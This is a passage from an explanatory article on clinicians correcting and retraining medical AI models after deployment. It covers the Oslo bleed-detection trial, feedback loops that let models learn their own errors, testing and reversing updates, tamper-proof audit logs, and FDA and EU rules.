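| Observers | 4.5 | 80% | 40% |
| Teachers, if teaching only increases trust | 5.5 | 90% | 50% |
| Teachers, if teaching makes trust more appropriate | 4.5 | 85% | 25% |

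A trust questionnaire doesn't measure whether clinicians can tell good advice from bad. If teaching the system only increased trust, scores would rise even though the clinicians who taught it were no better at this than those who only observed. Scores might also stay the same while teaching made trust more appropriate, for example by reducing the share of wrong advice that clinicians followed from 40% to 25%.

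Such a study wouldn't have to be very large. If the share of wrong advice followed varies between clinicians with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, about 28 clinicians in each role, or 84 in total, would give an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference. That is close to the median of 86 participants in the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed. It would be harder to get 28 clinicians to teach a model long enough to learn how it tends to behave, and then to test everyone again some months later, when the errors they corrected are no longer fresh in their minds.

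## Can clinicians keep teaching a model after it is in use?

A model that is accurate when a hospital installs it can get worse as medicine changes. Guan and Bates (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy*, describe a study of five models that predict the risk of heart surgery, based on British records from 2012 to 2019. The models' performance declined as the patients changed and some features became more or less important.

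Dataset shift of this kind is a strong reason for clinicians to keep teaching a model. A hospital may also adopt a new treatment that makes an old danger sign less serious, or its patients may differ from those in the training data. A clinician may notice such a change long before there are enough records to show it. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, argue for continual monitoring and updating. But Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) point out that updates also bring new risks, and few developers seem to plan for updates. *AI/ML Model Updating for Patient Safety in Healthcare* reviewed 390 studies of clinical models and found that only 9% mentioned plans for updates, although 98% of the models were still in research.

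### Forty corrected scans in Oslo

In the summer of 2024, radiologists in Oslo corrected VIOLA-AI, a model that searches CT scans for bleeding inside the skull, while it processed new patients' scans. *Examining Deployment and Refinement of the VIOLA-AI Intracranial Hemorrhage Model* (Liu, Nesvold and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. Over three months, 2,167 patients had such scans, and 154 had a bleed. Radiologists marked the model's false alarms, missed bleeds and wrong outlines. The researchers then added 40 scans with corrected outlines to the training data and retrained the model.

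They tested it on the summer's patients and on a separate hold-out set. These counts follow from the published rates:

| | Before the 40 scans | After the 40 scans |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds found among the summer's patients | 128 of 154 | 139 of 154 |
| Bleeds found in the hold-out set | 69 of 70 | 70 of 70 |
| False alarms on 150 difficult scans without a bleed | 17 | 16 |

The paper reports that specificity on the hold-out set fell from 94% to 90%, which would mean more false alarms, but these figures are probably misprints. Its accuracy and precision figures for that set fit a specificity of 89% for both versions of the model, the same as in the other test, which used the same 150 scans without a bleed.

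The 11 additional bleeds are weaker evidence than they seem. The first test included 154 bleeds, the same number radiologists confirmed that summer, so the 40 training scans were probably among them. A model usually does better on scans it has trained on. On the hold-out set, which the researchers kept out of training, the model found only one more bleed, but it had missed only one before. Liu and colleagues also credit radiologists' feedback with the whole improvement since the first version, though much of the gain came from an earlier round of training on 358 scans from outside the trial.

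Correcting 40 outlines would take about two hours at the three minutes per tumour that radiologists needed with nnInteractive. Finding the scans that need correction would take longer. If a radiologist spent 30 seconds comparing the model's output with each scan, 2,167 scans would take 18 hours. These rough estimates leave out the work of engineers who retrain the model and the testing of each new version. Most measured times for teaching come from single sessions, such as the 6 to 19 minutes that specialists spent correcting heat maps in the MEDebiaser study, so they are weak evidence of how much work it would take to teach a model for years.

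### How a model can learn its own mistakes

Retraining on new records can make a model worse if its earlier outputs have influenced them. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, describe how this could happen in intensive care:

1. The model wrongly predicts that a patient will die despite treatment.
2. Her doctors believe the prediction and switch her to palliative care, which relieves suffering but does not try to cure her.
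3. She dies, and the hospital records her death.
4. The next version trains on this record, in which the prediction looks correct. It becomes more likely to predict death for similar patients.

A hypothetical group of 1,000 patients shows how quickly the records can go wrong. With full treatment, 100 of them would die. The model correctly flags 80 of these, but it also flags 180 of the 900 who would survive. In the worst case, the doctors act on every alarm and all 180 of the patients it wrongly flagged die.

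| | With full treatment for everyone | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 100 | 280 |
| Alarms that were correct | 80 of 260 | 260 of 260 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 93% |

Most of the recorded deaths now result from the model's errors, yet the records make the model look nearly perfect. If the doctors acted on only half of the false alarms, there would be 190 recorded deaths instead of 280.

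Adam and colleagues simulated updating a model in use, with the records of about 31,000 intensive-care patients in Boston. They changed a survivor's label to "died" whenever the model predicted death and a simulated doctor accepted the prediction. When doctors accepted every prediction, the false-alarm rate kept rising with each update. A hospital that monitored only AUC would have missed the problem in one of these tests, where AUC hardly changed. AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, and their scores can all rise without changing the order.

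Without this feedback, a model that the researchers updated every year did much better than one they trained only on the first two years, but with the feedback, the model that was never updated did better. Doctors who followed only some of the predictions slowed the decline. The researchers also simulated doctors who became more sceptical as false alarms increased, which helped with one type of model but not with another.

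In the simulation, the false-alarm rate rose fastest when the algorithm made small updates using only the latest cases. This is a concern for interactive learning, which Amershi and colleagues describe as rapid and incremental. But the simulation used patients' outcomes as labels, and nobody can find out later whether a patient who died in palliative care would have survived with treatment. A radiologist who corrects an outline supplies the label herself, and a second radiologist can check it later against the scan.

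This problem can also affect images, though. In Oslo, the model returned its result after three minutes on average, and the radiologist's signed report took 35 minutes. A radiologist who saw the model's "no bleed" result and missed a small bleed would have reported a normal scan. If researchers later trained the next version with that report as the correct answer, it would learn to miss such bleeds too.

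In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) tested what makes the problem worse, again in simulations. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, a deep network deteriorated much faster than logistic regression because it was flexible enough to learn the wrong labels. This is a reason to prefer simple models even if nobody needs to read them. The simulations also suggest that reviewing a model's decisions helps protect it from learning its own errors. A model whose simulated reviewer caught half of its false alarms at random deteriorated less than a model with no reviewer but a stricter threshold that halved its false alarms.

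A common precaution before release is a silent trial, in which the model runs on current patients but nobody sees its output. The trial can't reveal this kind of feedback, because nobody acts on the predictions.

### When a helpful alert makes the records misleading

Correct predictions can also make the next version of a model less accurate. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. A doctor responds to the warning by giving fluids and a steroid, and the patient's blood pressure stays up. The record now shows a high-risk patient whose blood pressure never dropped, so the warning looks like a false alarm. A new version trained on many such records may learn that these patients are safe. The pneumonia models made a similar error about asthma, but here the model's own warning led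 to the treatment.

A successful model can also distort the data that other models learn from. University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes research in which the use of predictive models affected the later performance of those models and others. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* reports that family doctors in Scotland could already see one version of a score that predicts emergency admissions while researchers were developing the next. If the doctors kept some high-risk patients out of hospital, the new version would have learned from records that understated those patients' risk.

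The size of the effect depends on how often an alert changes what happens to the patient. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) investigated this for CHARTwatch, which has warned staff at a Toronto hospital about deteriorating patients since 2020. They surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians had already expected 36 of them, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. In simulations based partly on these observations, retraining on affected records lowered AUC by less than two percentage points each time, but the losses accumulated.

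Colacci and colleagues suggest removing patients from the training data if they had an alert but did not deteriorate. Some of them may have stayed well because of the alert. But this also removes ordinary false alarms, which a clinician would want the model to learn from. A clinician could help by recording which alerts changed her treatment, though this would take more of her time.

### Checking an update before it reaches patients

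A basic safeguard is to add corrections in batches, so that somebody can test each new version before it affects patients. In a test on income data, Adam and colleagues found that frequent updates did significantly more damage than rare ones if the algorithm discarded older data, but that frequency made no significant difference if it kept all the data. A hospital therefore has good reason to keep the original training data, although old records may no longer reflect current practice.

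The test should use a locked set of cases that nobody uses for training. It also has to be large enough. Suppose the set contains 100 patients with the disease and the current version finds 90 of them. The 95% margin of error on its sensitivity is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{100}} \approx 0.059$$

or about 6 percentage points. If the next version finds 87, the fall of 3 points is well within the margin, and the hospital would probably not notice that the model had become worse. Comparing the two versions patient by patient is more sensitive, but not by enough here. Even if the new version missed three patients whom the old one had found and found nobody new, a standard exact test would give *p* = 0.25.

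Reducing the margin to 3 points would require about 380 patients with the disease. At the rate of the Oslo trial, collecting that many bleeds would take seven and a half months, so a hospital that updated its model every month could not gather enough new cases to test one version before the next arrived. Small losses could also add up undetected if the hospital compared each version only with the previous one. If each of four updates lowered sensitivity by 3 points, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 78% without any single test raising an alarm. The hospital should therefore also compare each version with the first.

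A locked set becomes less useful over time. If developers repeatedly use it to choose between versions, as they did in Oslo, they may pick one that just happens to suit those cases. It also contains no patients who received treatments introduced after it was locked. The hospital therefore also needs recent cases, with labels that the model could not have influenced. Adam and colleagues recommend recording the clinician's opinion before and after she sees the prediction, but only for a random sample of patients, to limit disruption to her work. In *Performance changes due to differences among annotating radiologists for training data*, 12 radiologists likewise first marked lesions without the software's results, then revised their marks after seeing them.

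### Reversible updates

In a 2026 proposal for systems that learn from clinicians' corrections to outlines, Zhu argues that being able to undo an update matters more than learning quickly. By default, a correction changes only the current patient's outline, and the system then discards the correction. A separate monitor checks each change against a protected set of reference cases. If the change worsens performance on those cases by more than a set tolerance, the system returns to its previous state and passes the patient to a clinician.

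The monitor has to stay fixed. If it learned from the corrections it checks, a radiologist's misconception could change both the model and the monitor. Zhu also wants developers to report how often the system reverses an update, because a monitor that never triggers a reversal may not be working.

An independent monitor is feasible even for a commercial black box. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) describe one they built for software that detects bleeding in the skull. It imitates a panel of expert reviewers to estimate how far to trust each result, without access to the software's internal workings. They report that it sorted results by confidence in a test on 2,919 scans. But if the monitor's models share a weakness with the software, the monitor may assign high confidence to a wrong result.

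Corrections from one patient can affect later ones only after a stricter check. Zhu would store the kind of error and the direction of the correction, such as an outline that spills into bright tissue next to it. These kinds of error recur across many diseases, so the system could learn something useful from a patient whose disease it may never see again. What happens to a correction depends on who else makes it:

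| Pattern of corrections | Where it goes |
|---|---|
| Several readers make the same correction independently | The memory that all users share |
| One reader makes it repeatedly, but others don't | That reader's personal profile |
| One reader makes it once | Nowhere, since it expires with the case |
| Readers repeatedly disagree | A warning that sends similar cases to review |

This rule would block many slips and personal habits, but not a misunderstanding that several readers share, like the one about children on ventilators. As Zhu acknowledges, it would also delay learning from a specialist who knows something her colleagues don't. Holzinger's best case for interactive learning is a rare disease such as CADASIL, and a hospital may have only one doctor who knows it well. The proposal protects patients from her mistakes but leaves some of her knowledge unused. Nobody has yet tested whether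 the benefit outweighs the loss, because the proposal is a framework and not a working system.

An update's effects on patients and their records remain after the update is undone. If a faulty version ran for two months, the hospital also has to identify the records from those months and decide whether to exclude them from later training.

### An audit trail that nobody can secretly change

To identify these records, the hospital needs a reliable log of corrections, versions and outputs. *A tamper-proof audit and control system for the doctor in the loop*, which Holzinger co-wrote in 2016, explains why an ordinary database may not be enough. A doctor who made a mistake could alter the entry that led to a wrong treatment, and one who followed bad advice from the system needs proof of that advice because people are likely to blame her. According to the paper, protection against tampering is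 essential if doctors are to take part at all, since they remain responsible while losing some control.

The proposed log gives every entry a code, called a witness, that also depends on the entry before it:

$$w_i = H(w_{i-1} \,\|\, D_i \,\|\, t_i \,\|\, r_i)$$

*D<sub>i</sub>* is the new entry, *t<sub>i</sub>* is the time and *r<sub>i</sub>* is a secret random number. The symbol ∥ joins these items end to end. *H* is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. A tiny change to the text produces a completely different code, and nobody can recover the text from the code.

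For example, a radiologist marks a shadow as a scar on Monday, and the model is retrained with her correction on Wednesday. On Friday the patient turns out to have cancer, and someone changes Monday's entry to "tumour". The entry no longer matches Monday's witness. The person can't calculate a new witness without the secret number, and a new one wouldn't match Wednesday's witness anyway. An independent organisation, which holds the starting value for the random numbers, checks the log by replaying the entries from a trusted backup. The first witness that doesn't match shows where somebody interfered.

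The design depends on doctors entering correct information. The log can prove that the radiologist wrote "scar" on Monday, but not that the shadow was a scar. Like any record of corrections, the log helps hold people accountable but doesn't make the model less opaque.

### What American and European rules allow

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many AI models. A manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve future updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their impact.

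The FDA authorises planned changes as part of the original application, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024). The manufacturer can then make them without a new application each time. Other changes may still need one, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). For instance, the maker of a bleed detector might plan to retrain it every six months on corrected scans and release the new version only if it passes a specified test. Teaching the same model to detect tumours would probably fall outside that plan. The guidance is not legally binding, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens.

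These plans concern the learning loop because they govern how a model may change, but they don't require clinicians to teach it. They also leave the manufacturer in charge of updates, so a radiologist's correction may take months to reach the model she uses. By then she may not remember the correction, and she can't easily see its effect and respond. This delay resembles the slow process with the biochemists that Amershi and colleagues contrasted with interactive learning.

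In the European Union, AI systems that count as medical devices must comply with both the AI Act and the older law on medical devices. Goisauf and colleagues write that most commercial AI devices in radiology appear to be "high risk" under the Act. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding a system's limits, staying alert to automation bias, overriding its output and stopping it. This rule covers human oversight of how decisions are made, so a hospital could comply with it using a model that never learns from anyone's overrides.

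Article 15 also requires the makers of a high-risk system that continues to learn after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later input. Adam and colleagues simulated this kind of feedback.

The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the National Law Review reported in July 2026. The earlier date is for uses that the Act itself lists, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency. The later one is for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, so it should apply to medical devices.

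It is unclear whether any approved medical device learns from its users' corrections. The Oslo model does not qualify, because its results carried the label "not approved for clinical use". Shimaya's method would not qualify either, because a radiologist's feedback changes only the current patient's result, not the model. The FDA's plans appear to allow a device that learns from its users if the manufacturer specifies the changes and tests in advance.
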